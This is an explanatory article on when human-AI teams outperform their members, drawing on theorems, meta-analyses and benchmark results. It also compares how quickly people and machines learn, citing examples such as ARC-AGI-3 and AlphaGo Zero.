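In their example, doctors grade the severity of a disease from 0 to 5 and are off by 0.75 grades on average, while a machine is off by 0.5. There are two equally common types of patient. On the first type, the doctors are off by 1.15 and the machine by 0.2. On the second, the doctors are off by 0.35 and the machine by 0.8. If the team gives the doctors' judgement a weight of 0.25 for the first type and 0.75 for the second, it is off by 0.45 on average.

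Now suppose the two members differ less, but their overall averages are unchanged. The doctors are off by 1 and 0.5 on the two types, and the machine by 0.35 and 0.65. The same sensible weights give an error of 0.53, slightly worse than the machine alone. If the doctors get the weights badly wrong, at 0.9 and 0.1, the error is 0.79, which is worse than either member alone.

When the machine is better overall, the condition for synergy is that the average of w × (a − h) over all cases is above zero. This is another form of the counting rule, because trusting the person where the person is better has to gain more than trusting the person elsewhere loses. The model also raises a fairness problem, since a team with synergy must have at least one type of case on which it does no better than the unaided person. In the first example, the doctors' error on the second type of patient rises from 0.35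 to 0.46.

The result depends on the assumption that the team's error on each type lies between those of its members. This is reasonable when the team chooses between two answers, but it can fail when the team estimates a number. If a person values a house at $280,000, a machine values it at $320,000 and it sells for $300,000, their average is exactly right. With independent errors of equal size, a 50–50 average halves the mean squared error, even though the weight never changes.

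*Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* uses a more demanding benchmark, comparing the team with the better of the two answers on each case instead of with the better member overall. A team that only chooses between the two answers can at best match this benchmark, and only by choosing correctly every time. The X-ray doctors gained 9 points over their better member but would still fall short of it.

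### Why confidence is not enough

A person who doesn't know which types of case the machine is good at could still follow whoever is more confident. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) showed in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that no rule of this kind is safe, even when both judges know exactly how reliable they are.

One theorem concerns rules that take the probabilities given by calibrated judges and return a yes or a no. Calibrated means that, for example, exactly 90% of the patients to whom a judge gives a 90% chance of illness are ill. Any rule that never does worse than the *less* accurate judge must always follow the same judge, except when another judge is completely certain. So any rule that really combines the two will do worse than both in some situations.

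The proof constructs such a situation for every possible rule. The same construction gives this example with 82 patients:

| Patients | Truth | Doctor's estimate | Machine's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | ill | 90% | 100% |
| 4 | healthy | 90% | 20% |
| 1 | ill | 100% | 20% |
| 36 | ill | 100% | 90% |
| 4 | healthy | 20% | 90% |
| 1 | ill | 20% | 100% |

Both judges are perfectly calibrated. For instance, the doctor gives 40 patients a 90% chance of illness, and 36 of them are ill. If each judge calls a patient ill whenever the estimate is above 50%, each makes 5 mistakes. But if the team follows whichever judge is more confident, it makes 8, because it calls all 8 healthy patients ill. Averaging the two estimates gives the same 8 mistakes.

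An estimate of 90% means something different once the other judge's estimate is known. Most of the patients to whom the doctor gives 90% are ill, but none of those to whom the machine also gives 20% are. Someone who had kept a record of how patients with each pair of estimates turned out could get all 82 patients right.

Peng and colleagues discuss several ways around the theorem. Following a judge who is certain and calibrated is always safe, so a team could put one member in charge and let the other step in only for obvious errors. This fits Meehl's broken-leg case, although people who feel certain are not always right. Judges whose errors are independent offer another way around the theorem. By Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, three independent jurors who are each right 70% of the time reach a correct majority verdict 78% of the time. But nobody can guarantee that a person and a machine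 err independently, and two judges who disagree have no majority.

The remaining way around the theorem is to learn from past cases how the two judges behave together. Peng and colleagues conclude that successful collaboration depends on this. The theorem concerns only guarantees that hold in every imaginable situation, so a rule that fails in a contrived one may still work well in a real clinic. It also applies only to the count of right and wrong answers. If the score is the squared error of a probability, an average of the two estimates never does worse than the worse judge.

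### Merging answers statistically

*Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) had already presented a method that learns this joint behaviour. In the experiment, 145 people sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bears, boats and ovens, and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image-recognition programs, each tested with several amounts of extra training, sorted the same photographs.

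The model assumes that each judge has a hidden score for every category, which tends to be higher for the correct one. It uses photographs with known answers to estimate how accurate each judge's scores are and how strongly the two judges' scores are correlated. For a new photograph, it finds the category that best explains both judges' answers and confidence. Neither the person nor the program receives the other's answers.

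The scores of a person and a program had a correlation of about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 for two people and 0.65 to 0.75 for two programs, so a mixed pair gave the model more independent evidence. The merged answers were also more accurate when the model used both judges' confidence and corrected for their habitual mistakes than when it did neither. Accuracy rose from 89.5% to 93.3% on the least distorted photographs and from 63.6% to 74.8% on the most distorted ones.

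Steyvers and colleagues counted a mixed pair of one person and one program as a success only if it beat both a pair of people and a pair of programs. This is usually harder than beating a single program, and it is a fair test for someone who could simply run a second program. A mixed pair passed only when the person and the program were about equally accurate, within a fairly narrow band. Even if their scores had been completely uncorrelated, the pair could have passed only if the gap in their accuracy stayed below a certain limit.

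In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) looked for an exact limit of this kind. Their bounds cover any rule that combines two judges' answers and confidence. Their central claim is that such a rule can beat the better judge only if the correlation between the judges' errors is below a threshold. Above it, the judges disagree mostly when both are unsure, so confidence no longer indicates whom to follow. For two equally accurate judges on a yes-or-no question, they put the threshold at roughly the judges' accuracy. For K possible answers, they divide it by √(K − 1), so a threshold of 0.75 for two answers falls to 0.19 for sixteen.

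The model was tested on 4,000 person-program pairs from the photograph data. The 2,153 pairs below the threshold gained 4.2 percentage points on average, while the 1,847 above it gained 0.3, not distinguishable from zero. The model's predictions of team accuracy were off by 2.1 points on average. Among pairs below the threshold, gains were also larger when one judge's confidence was much more informative than the other's.

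The general formula is less convincing than this fit. Guo and colleagues say that it is exact only for judges near 50% accuracy, and it can go badly wrong elsewhere. For the person and machine in the worked example, who are 70% and 90% accurate, it gives a threshold of 1.43. A correlation cannot exceed 1, so the formula would always allow a gain, yet counting shows that none is possible at a correlation of 0.51. Guo and colleagues also remark that nearly perfect judges need almost uncorrelated errors, although a threshold close to the judges' accuracy would allow a high correlation. The data support the broader point that shared errors limit what merging can achieve, but a hospital shouldn't use the formula to decide whether its doctors can improve on a 95% accurate program.

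The bounds also do not cover discussion that produces new answers. For example, a radiologist might say "fracture" and a program "healthy", and the radiologist might then notice a tumour while looking into the disagreement. Neither gave that answer at first, so a rule for merging the original answers could not have produced it.

### When nobody knows how good the machine is

Statistical merging requires cases with known answers, which can be scarce when the machine or the task is new. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, consider a forecaster who knows how reliable their own forecasts are but not how reliable the machine's are. The forecaster can compare the two sets of forecasts as often as they like, but finding out what really happened is hard. For example, a language model can predict the results of a thousand experiments in an afternoon, but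 running them may take a scientist years.

If the forecaster knew exactly how both sets of forecasts related to the truth, any new information in the machine's forecasts would help. Without that knowledge, the forecaster can be sure of an improvement only if

γ < δ × n.

Here γ is the largest possible covariance between the errors (how much they vary together), δ is the smallest possible covariance between the machine's forecasts and the truth, and n is the share of the variation in the forecaster's own signal that is noise. If the errors tend to go in opposite directions, γ is negative and any guaranteed skill in the machine, however small, is enough. If they tend to go in the same direction, the machine has to be better or the forecaster worse.

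Byun and Wilder checked this with two OpenAI models, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. On general forecasting questions, human and machine errors had a correlation of 0.96, and the cautious way of combining the forecasts gave no improvement. Part of such a correlation may come from unforeseeable events, which push everyone's errors in the same direction. On predictions of the results of 43 social science experiments, the correlation was 0.22, and combining the predictions reduced squared error by about 3%. Asking the model to reason as a contrarian made that correlation negative and increased the reduction to about 6%, but this was the only one of 12 pairings of prompt and task where the correlation changed sign.

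This work compares the team with the person alone, so even a guaranteed improvement is augmentation and not necessarily synergy. Still, it shows that machine forecasts that are useless to someone new to the system can be useful to someone who has seen how a few hundred of them turned out.

### Learning over time

The conditions so far treat the abilities of the person and the machine as fixed, so they leave out the process of gaining that experience. Ferrario and colleagues point out that researchers can establish synergy only afterwards, on cases with known answers. They add that current definitions do not specify whether synergy should last as people learn and developers update the machine.

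In the worked example, suppose a person at first settles 70% of disagreements with the 90% machine correctly. The team gets 868 of the 1,000 cases right, fewer than the machine. With practice the person reaches 85%, and the team gets 919 right, more than the machine. Then the developer releases the 98% version. If the person still settles 85% of disagreements correctly, the team gets 948 right, its best result yet but 32 fewer than the machine alone. Whether the team has synergy depends on when someone measures it, and over a longer period on whether the person improves faster than the standard needed to beat the machine rises.

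*AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) includes human learning in its model. An algorithm chooses which medical tests a doctor should order, and the doctor interprets the results. In the paper's example, three tests have correct weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in the diagnosis, but the doctor believes the weights are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.15. Using a test adds the square of the doctor's mistake in its weight to the error of the diagnosis, and leaving it out adds the square of its correct weight. The first test is the most informative, but using it adds 0.25 to the error, while leaving it out adds only 0.09.

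For a single patient, the algorithm should therefore leave out the best test. The error is 0.0925 with the other two tests and 0.2525 with all three. But a doctor who never uses the best test never learns to read it. If the doctor learns a test's correct weight after one use, the loss from ordering all three is 0.2525 for the first patient and zero afterwards, while the loss from ordering only the two familiar tests is at least 0.09 for every patient. Ordering all three then gives a lower total loss from the third patient on.

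Noti and colleagues prove that the algorithm should choose more informative tests when the doctor learns more efficiently, or when it gives more weight to future patients. The doctor in their model always learns the correct weights eventually, but real doctors may not. If this doctor needed ten uses to learn a test, and made the full initial error each time, ordering all three tests would produce a net benefit only from the 28th patient. If the hospital replaced the first test before then, it would have done better not to teach the doctor to use that test.

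## How fast people and machines learn

A doctor who needs ten patients to learn a new test is a fast learner if patients are scarce, but a slow one if the hospital replaces the test every month. Whether people or machines learn faster can likewise depend on whether we count the examples they need, the hours, the money, or how many others can use the result. A learner that needs few examples is called *sample-efficient*, even if it spends a long time on each one.

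### Ten bits per second

The best-known figure for human slowness comes from two biologists at the California Institute of Technology. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information per second, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers. Their main example is an advanced typist who copies a manuscript at 120 words a minute. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, because a reader can often guess the next letter. The typist's rate is therefore

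2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s.

Slow finger movements do not seem to explain this. In blindfolded speedcubing, a contestant studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, then solves it without looking. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so memorising one means taking in about 65 bits. A record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, taking in about 11.8 bits per second before making a move. Champions at memorising binary digits manage about 5 bits per second, and champions at memorising packs of cards manage about 18. Zheng and Meister also list 28 to 45 bits per second for reading and 39 for speech, so "about 10" is a rough figure.

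One objection is that the body does far more than this. Paradromics, a company that develops brain implants, calculates that it takes about 465 bits per second to describe the positions of 14 groups of joints, with 10 possible positions each, ten times a second. But this treats every joint as independent of the others and of where it was a moment earlier, and counts differences that may not matter to the task. Zheng and Meister's rate includes only distinctions that change the outcome, according to *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), so pressing a key harder adds nothing if the text stays the same. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called their findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but thought that unconscious processes such as walking could have much higher rates, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025).

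Zheng and Meister doubt that unconscious learning from everything people see adds much to what they learn. They cite experiments in which growing up surrounded by vertical stripes changed the wiring of kittens' visual cortex. If the kittens learned perfectly that lines lie within a 40-degree range instead of the full 180, they acquired log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits.

A person can take in and act on at most 10 bits per second, but learning about a machine rarely comes near that limit. Suppose there are a million equally plausible rules for where a machine errs, and only one is true. Identifying the true rule takes 20 bits, so at 10 bits per second someone could be told it in two seconds. Working it out from experience takes much longer, because each case reveals only whether the machine was right, and seeing a reliable machine be right again gives little information. If the machine is right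 90% of the time, each outcome carries at most 0.47 bits on average, so the person needs at least 43 cases. At 98%, each outcome carries at most 0.14 bits on average, and the minimum rises to about 142 cases. A second machine learning the rule from the same outcomes would need at least as many cases.

### The law of practice

People get faster at a task with repetition, but each repetition helps less than the one before. The psychologists Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom reviewed many measurements of this in 1981 and concluded that they usually follow a power law:

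time for attempt n = B × n^(−α),

where B is the time for the first attempt and α is the rate of learning. If α is 0.32, each doubling of practice cuts the time by about 20%. A case that takes 10 minutes at first takes 8 minutes the second time, 6.4 the fourth and just over 1 the 1,024th. The second case saves two minutes, while the last 512 together bring the time down by only about 16 seconds.

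People can keep getting faster at a task for a very long time. In a 1959 study, Edward Crossman found that operators of cigar-making machines were still getting faster after about two years and some 3 million cigars. Their speed levelled off as they approached the machine's cycle time, which limited how fast they could work.

Andrew Heathcote and colleagues argued in 2000 that the power law is partly a product of averaging fast and slow learners together. An exponential curve, in which each attempt achieves a fixed share of the remaining improvement, fitted individual learners better. On either curve, most of the improvement comes early. This helps people adapt to a new machine, but those who have to start again every few weeks will spend much of their time in the early, slow and error-prone part of the curve. The power law also mostly describes how quickly people do a task, and a doctor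 can become very quick at signing off a program's diagnoses without getting better at spotting the wrong ones.

### Millions of games in three days

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, presented in 2017, is the classic example of fast machine learning. It started with the rules and random play, and learned only from games against itself, playing 4.9 million in three days. It then won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

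AlphaGo Zero learned Go far faster than any person could, but it needed many more games. Someone who played ten games a day for 30 years would finish about 110,000, or one for every 45 that AlphaGo Zero played, and people become professionals with far fewer. This comparison somewhat overstates how efficiently people learn from playing, since Go students also learn from books and teachers, which pass on centuries of other players' knowledge.

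AlphaGo Zero did not need to learn efficiently from each game because games of Go are quick to simulate and always end with a definite result. It played more than 1,100 games a minute. Playing the same games one at a time, at an hour each, would have taken about 560 years. A hospital cannot treat patients that quickly to find out which diagnoses were right, so a machine that has to learn from new patients gets its evidence at about the same pace as the doctors.

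Language models also need enormous numbers of examples. Meta trained its Llama 3 models of 2024 on about 15 trillion tokens, which are pieces of words averaging about four characters. At one bit per character, that is about 60 trillion bits. Zheng and Meister calculate that a person who took in information at full speed, day and night, for 100 years would acquire about 30 billion bits, or less than 4 gigabytes. The models' training text held about 2,000 times as much information as a person could absorb in those 100 years, though the models also cover more subjects and languages than any person knows.

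Copying makes up for the large amount of training a model needs. A developer trains a model once and can then run the same weights on as many computers as it can afford. If a million copies of AlphaGo Zero were in use, its training would average about five games per copy. A medical school has to teach every doctor separately, and what one doctor learns from experience reaches the others slowly, through talk, articles and courses. But copies of a model also make the same mistakes, so a second copy is a poor check on the first.

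### Unfamiliar games

AlphaGo Zero's training shows little about how a finished model copes with something new. A better test of adaptation speed is to give people and machines a task that is new to both and count how much experience each needs. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced such a test, a set of puzzle games on a grid of coloured squares. The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation created it and released it in March 2026. Players know which actions are available, but must try them to find out what they do and what the goal is. Later levels combine the rules in harder ways.

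For each level that an AI system completes, the score is

(h / a)²,

where a is the number of actions the system took and h is a human baseline. A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Fewer actions than the baseline can earn up to 115% on a level, which can make up for a weaker level elsewhere in the game.

The best AI score on the test rose from 0.51% at release to 7.78% by July (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 100% (ARC Prize, *Results*). ARC Prize had expected people to still need fewer actions than AI systems even after those systems learned to finish the games. But an earlier version from September, GPT-6 Astra, beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used about half as many actions on average (ARC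 Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes the 458 members of the public in San Francisco whose first attempts set the baseline. For each level, the baseline is the median number of actions among people who completed that level. It excludes those who gave up or ran out of time. On the 25 public games, people finished 145 of 342 attempts (42%). When AI scores were still below 1%, the forum commenter momom2 complained that this choice of baseline made people look too good. Now that AI systems beat the baseline, it understates their lead over a typical person.

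However, the scoring favours the machines in another way. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that only actions count, so a model can reason for any length of time before each one without lowering its score. *VISTA* (2026) reports that people had at most 30 minutes per game. They also earned $5 for each game they solved and nothing for using fewer actions, so they had good reason to press a button and see what happened. The test therefore shows that the best models now need less experience than people to learn a small, unfamiliar game, but not that they learn it in less time.

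Within months, AI models went from costing more per game than people to costing less. In September, GPT-6 Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games that *Schema* (2026) counts in the set. ARC Prize paid people about $13 per game before bonuses. In November, *Tycho* (2026) tested a smaller OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on the 25 public games in a simple set-up. Each run cost $23 to $28, or about a dollar a game. The model solved all 25 games in two runs and 24 in the third.

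The November result is weaker evidence of learning, because the public games had been online since March and the model's training data may have included them or discussions of them. Its runs took only 18 to 34% more actions than the best route through the games, which leaves little room for exploration. That could mean the model worked out the rules very quickly, or that it had already picked up some of them in training.

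These games are also clearer and more predictable than most work. Their rules never change, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and players can tell when they have completed a level. Someone who has to learn when a diagnostic program is wrong may get no such clear feedback for months.

### What a model keeps

An AI model can adapt during a session without any change to its weights. At each step, the model receives the text of the session so far, called the context, so a rule it worked out 50 moves ago can guide its next move if the rule is still in that text. How well this works depends heavily on the software around the model.

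ARC Prize tests models in two ways. In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. In the other, it also keeps its earlier reasoning, and the developer's software condenses the record when it gets too long. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the fuller record but 70.3% in the standard set-up. For Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the scores were 97.5% and 49.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score in the standard set-up, 81.2%.

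Older models depended on the set-up even more. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when the set-up preserved its reasoning and condensed its record. Zeng and colleagues raised the same model's score on the public games from 13% to 95%. They had it write its theory of each game as a program, test the program against everything it had seen, and use it to plan. They also reran games with low scores and kept the better result, which accounts for some of the gain. Still, when an AI system seems slow to adapt at work, the model may be capable but running in software that discards what the model has learned.

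When a session ends, the model's weights are the same as before. Suppose a hospital buys a scanner that leaves a faint streak on its images, and the diagnostic program mistakes the streak for a lesion. The program will repeat the error with every new patient unless someone writes a note about the streak and the software puts the note into the context each time. Then every copy of the program in the hospital can use the note the same morning, sooner than word would spread among the radiologists. But notes work best for knowledge that people can put into words, and a radiologist's ability to judge a doubtful shadow, learned over thousands of scans, would be hard to write down.

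A lasting change of that sort requires new weights, which developers normally produce in a separate round of training. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Downes, 2026) discusses a November paper in which Jiajun Fan and colleagues tried to remove this division. They gave a model with 27 billion weights access to those weights and to its own graded answers, and let it work out what to edit. *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one edit raised the model's accuracy by 6.6 percentage points on 490 maths problems it had not seen. The model had found and weakened an internal pattern that separated its finished answers from those that ran out of space.

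Downes thinks the paper could mark a major turning point. But the model learned from graded answers, which many workplaces cannot supply, and fixing a general habit of running out of space falls short of learning the peculiarities of one clinic. Training a network on new material can also damage what it learned earlier, a long-standing problem called catastrophic forgetting. And if each customer's copy changed its own weights, the developer would have thousands of different models to test instead of one. As of late 2026, models adapt very well within a session and developers replace them often, but lasting learning on the job is still at the research stage.

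### Before the next version arrives

To be useful in a team, a person has to learn where the current machine makes mistakes while it is still in use, but does not have to learn the task faster than the machine did. According to ARC Prize's list of release dates, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026, GPT-6 on 2 September, GPT-6.1 on 29 September and GPT-6.2 on 17 November. Each of the first three was the company's newest model for four to eight weeks.

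In the earlier example with the 90% accurate machine, the person had to go through about 430 cases to see 30 machine errors they could correct. If each case takes half a minute, like the hotel reviews, that takes about three and a half hours, and the person has weeks left to use what they have learned. If each case takes an hour, they need 11 weeks of full-time work, and a newer version will probably be out before they finish. With the 98% accurate machine, seeing 30 such errors takes about 18 hours even at half a minute per case.

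The premise that people are the slow learners is therefore strongest for long cases with delayed or missing answers, especially when the machine's developer can train it on a fast simulation. It also holds for work in which the situation changes too fast for people to practise. Zheng and Meister expect such work to spread, because people built roads for drivers who process 10 bits per second and could rebuild them for machines once people no longer drive. For short cases with prompt answers, the premise gives little reason to remove the person. It is weakest when what must be learned is local and lasting, like the streak on the clinic's scans, because the person will remember it next month, but the machine will retain it only if somebody has arranged for that.

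People may also have less to relearn than the release dates suggest. Users can often stay with an older version for a while, and a new version may keep some of the old one's weaknesses. If half of what a person knows about the machine's errors still applies after each update, they have much less to relearn each time.

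## One-session experiments taken together

Most measurements of human-machine teams come from experiments that end after a single session, long before a developer could replace the machine. The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues pools many of them. It covers experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured people alone, a machine alone and the two together on the same task. Of the 5,126 papers the search found, 74 qualified. These reported 106 experiments, many with several conditions, which gave 370 effect sizes. Each effect size compares a team with its members and is expressed as Hedges' g.

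### The average team

On average, the teams did worse than the better of their two members but better than the person alone. The pooled value for synergy was −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values that fit the data reasonably well) from −0.39 to −0.07. For augmentation it was 0.64, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.74. If individual scores typically vary by 10 percentage points, the average team would score about 2 points less than the better member and about 6 points more than the person alone.

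The figure of −0.23 compares the team with its better member, which was the person in a third of the comparisons, so it does not measure how much people worsen the machine's results. The average team scored 0.30 higher than the machine alone, though the interval from −0.03 to 0.62 includes zero. The teams did clearly worse than their machines only where the machine alone was better than the person alone.

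| Experiments | Effect sizes | Team against better member | Team against person | Team against machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| Machine better alone | 249 | −0.54 | 0.74 | −0.53 |
| Person better alone | 121 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 2.20 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | 0.19 | 0.52 | 1.07 |
| Published 2020 | 68 | −0.56 | 0.64 | −0.21 |
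| Published 2021 | 107 | −0.47 | 0.60 | −0.11 |
| Published 2022 | 130 | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Published 2023 | 65 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

(Each column comes from a separate statistical model, so figures that ought to agree, such as 0.46 and 0.40 for the better person, differ slightly.)

The overall average therefore depends heavily on which tasks researchers chose. Weighting the two groups by their number of effect sizes gives about −0.21, close to the published figure. If the person had been better than the machine in half the comparisons, the same rough calculation would give −0.04. The results also vary widely. Although the average was a loss, the team beat both members in 140 of 315 comparisons (44%) among decision tasks scored by accuracy.

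Decision tasks, in which people choose between options or estimate a number, had a pooled synergy of −0.27 (interval −0.44 to −0.10). Creation tasks, such as writing a summary, had +0.19 (−0.09 to 0.48), which is not significantly above zero, but the difference between the two types of task is significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work mixes inspiration, which people are good at, with a lot of routine filling-in that a machine can do. In the creation tasks, teams beat the machine by 1.07 and the person by only 0.52, so the person was probably better than the machine in most of them. That could be a simpler explanation for most of the advantage of creation tasks.

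Something similar may explain the rise in synergy from −0.56 in 2020 to 0.11 in 2023, which the researchers describe as a potential sign of progress. The teams' lead over unaided people hardly changed between 2020 and 2022, while their score against the machine alone rose from −0.21 to 0.82. Later experiments seem to have used machines that were weaker relative to their participants and therefore easier for the teams to beat.

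The average loss is fairly robust. It stays between −0.28 and −0.19 when any single result, experiment or paper is left out, and Vaccaro and colleagues found no sign that journals favoured one kind of result on synergy. They did find such signs for augmentation, so that estimate, 0.64, may be somewhat too high.

But rare, serious errors barely affect the average. A referee raised this objection in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, and the researchers responded by recommending measures that account for how serious each error is.

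### Birds, satellites and hotel reviews

Whether people or the machine performed better alone made more difference than any other factor the researchers examined. They hypothesize that people who are better than the machine at a task are also better at deciding when to trust it. They illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, because these used the same interface, pool of online workers and machine accuracy for three tasks. On the hotel review task, both people alone and the team did worse than the machine. On the bird task, people alone were right 81% of the time, the machine 73% and the team 90%.

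In the bird test, participants sorted 30 photographs into ten species. The mock machine made seven of its eight errors on wrens and woodpeckers. A person who can tell a red-headed woodpecker from a red-bellied one can immediately see that the machine has mixed them up. Participants had no such easy way to spot errors in the review test. Each question had only two possible answers, so judging whether the machine was right was the same problem as answering the question, and unaided participants answered correctly only 55% of the time.

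Arithmetic could also explain the results, since a team needs to correct more errors when its machine is better. A rough calculation separates the two effects. If person and machine erred independently, exactly one of them would be right on about 48% of the reviews and 36% of the birds. To beat its better member, the reviews team had to settle 69% of these cases correctly, and it managed about 60%. The bird team needed 61% and managed about 86%. The bird team had an easier target, but it was also far better at choosing between the two answers, as the hypothesis predicts.

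However, the 90% comes from participants who were shown a warning with every wren and woodpecker, of the same kind as in the reviews test. Participants who saw the machine's answers without warnings did not do significantly better than people with no machine. The result therefore shows what skilled people can do once somebody has given them a mental model, but gives little evidence of whether they would have formed one themselves. The experiment was also small, with about 25 people in each group, and the gain over unaided people could be from 0 to 16 percentage points.

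The third task fits the hypothesis less well. Participants classified satellite images, and the machine tended to confuse clouds with glaciers and meadows with golf courses. People alone were right about 90% of the time, far more often than the machine, and could correct its errors on those images without being warned. This team should have done well under the hypothesis, but Cabrera and colleagues found no significant difference between people with and without the machine. People made so few errors that the machine had little to add. Knowing when to trust a machine helps only if the machine is right in enough of the cases where the person is wrong.

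A team can avoid the question of trust by dividing the task in advance. Only three of the 106 experiments did so, the ones with physical therapists, image sorting and edited summaries. Their four effect sizes had a pooled synergy of 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, which is too wide to support any conclusion. In MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), a press release about the study, Vaccaro nevertheless said that it can be better to leave some tasks entirely to people and others entirely to AI. She added that many organisations may overestimate how well their current combinations work.

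### Thirty cases and no answers

Berger and colleagues re-examined the same 74 papers to see what chance participants had to learn. The typical experiment was one session of 30 cases, with no practice beforehand and no *outcome feedback*, meaning that nobody told participants the correct answer after each case. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with feedback, and only three of those 10 examined how people's use of the machine changed from case to case. The others reported an average over the whole session, which mixes the first attempts with the last. A separate survey that Berger and colleagues cite found outcome feedback in only 6 of 124 studies of people making decisions with AI.

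They then compared synergy with and without feedback. The table gives 95% credible intervals, which contain the true value with 95% probability if the statistical model is right. A Bayes factor shows how much better the data fit a real effect than no effect. A value of 1 favours neither. Researchers usually treat values below 3 as weak evidence and values above 10 as strong evidence.

| Experiments | Feedback | Synergy | 95% interval | Bayes factor |
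|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | No | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 | 1.4 |
| All | Yes | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 | 0.92 |
| With AI explanations | No | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 | 17.1 |
| With AI explanations | Yes | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 | 4.0 |
| Without explanations | No | −0.14 | −0.40 to 0.10 | 0.47 |
| Without explanations | Yes | −0.02 | −0.41 to 0.28 | 0.44 |

Of these six estimates, only the loss for teams with explanations but no feedback is clearly different from zero. The intervals for the two positive estimates include zero. Across all experiments, the difference between teams with and without feedback was 0.34 (−0.01 to 0.69), with a Bayes factor of 2.4, which is weak evidence. Among experiments where the machine explained its answers, the difference was 0.60 (0 to 0.94), with a Bayes factor of 21.

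This would explain why the original meta-analysis found that explanations made no difference to synergy. Berger and colleagues think that an explanation helps mainly when people can find out afterwards whether the answer was right. For example, a program might explain that it called a hotel review fake because the review never mentions the hotel's location. People need to see the correct answers to learn whether that is a good reason. Otherwise they can only judge whether it sounds convincing, which it may even when the answer is wrong.

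None of the 74 studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the comparison is between experiments that also differed in their tasks, machines and participants. Any of these differences could be the real cause. Berger and colleagues checked the features that the original meta-analysis had considered, one at a time, and feedback kept its positive association with synergy in all 12 checks. But the 24 effect sizes with both explanations and feedback come from at most five papers, and a single image-classification study may have supplied up to half of the 98 effect sizes with feedback.

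The published peer review contains a further hint, though a weak one because it rests on only five papers. When the referee doubted that teams would often beat their better member, the researchers listed five papers in reply that had found synergy. Four of the five are also on Berger and colleagues' list of papers with feedback, although only about one paper in seven gave any. The researchers compiled their list no later than 2024, before the re-analysis, so they had no reason to favour papers with feedback.

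One of those four is *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, in which participants judged the sentiment of product reviews or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, re-analysed its 65,840 answers from 1,621 people. On average, the teams beat both the person and the machine working alone, but almost all the gain came from people following the machine when it was right. On every question the machine got wrong, people who saw its advice did worse than people who had none. The teams achieved only 21 to 38% of the gain possible for someone who always knew which answer to choose. So even in one of the best-known successes, feedback did not teach people to catch the machine's errors. For the logic questions, Riedl and Weidmann found that the synergy might not carry over to new questions.

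### Slow learners or nothing to learn

The average loss may mean either that people could not learn quickly enough to be useful or that the experiments gave them nothing to learn from.

Experiments without feedback cannot distinguish a very fast learner from a very slow one, because both would finish with much the same knowledge of the machine. If a machine is right 90% of the time, 30 cases contain about three errors, and a participant without feedback can recognise an error only by already knowing the right answer. Nearly three-quarters of the effect sizes come from conditions without feedback, so the average of −0.23 is mostly not a measure of adaptation speed.

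With feedback, the quickest thing to learn is that the machine is better overall and therefore worth copying. Suppose a person is right 55% of the time and a machine 73%, as with the hotel reviews, and their errors are independent. After 30 cases with feedback, about nine people in ten would have seen the machine get more answers right than they did. If the person is right 75% of the time and the machine 80%, only about six in ten would have. Learning which kinds of case the machine gets wrong takes far longer, and can require hundreds of cases.

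Thirty cases with feedback should therefore remove much of the loss without producing reliable synergy. The pooled results fit this, since the figure is −0.17 without feedback and hard to distinguish from zero with it. Berger and colleagues also had case-by-case data for three of the studies, in which participants learned to go along with a better machine over the session only when they had informative signals.

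Still, information alone is not always enough. Participants in the reviews test were told that the machine was 90% accurate, which gave them a strong reason to copy it, yet they scored below it. Perhaps people believe a machine's record only after watching it for a while, or feel that they should sometimes disagree with it because they are being paid to judge reviews.

In some experiments, the problem may be the design rather than the participants. Berger and colleagues cite an argument by Jessica Hullman and colleagues that many studies of AI advice did not give participants enough information to work out the right response. Even a perfectly rational person would have fallen short in these studies, so their results cannot show that human learning is slow or that human judgement is biased.

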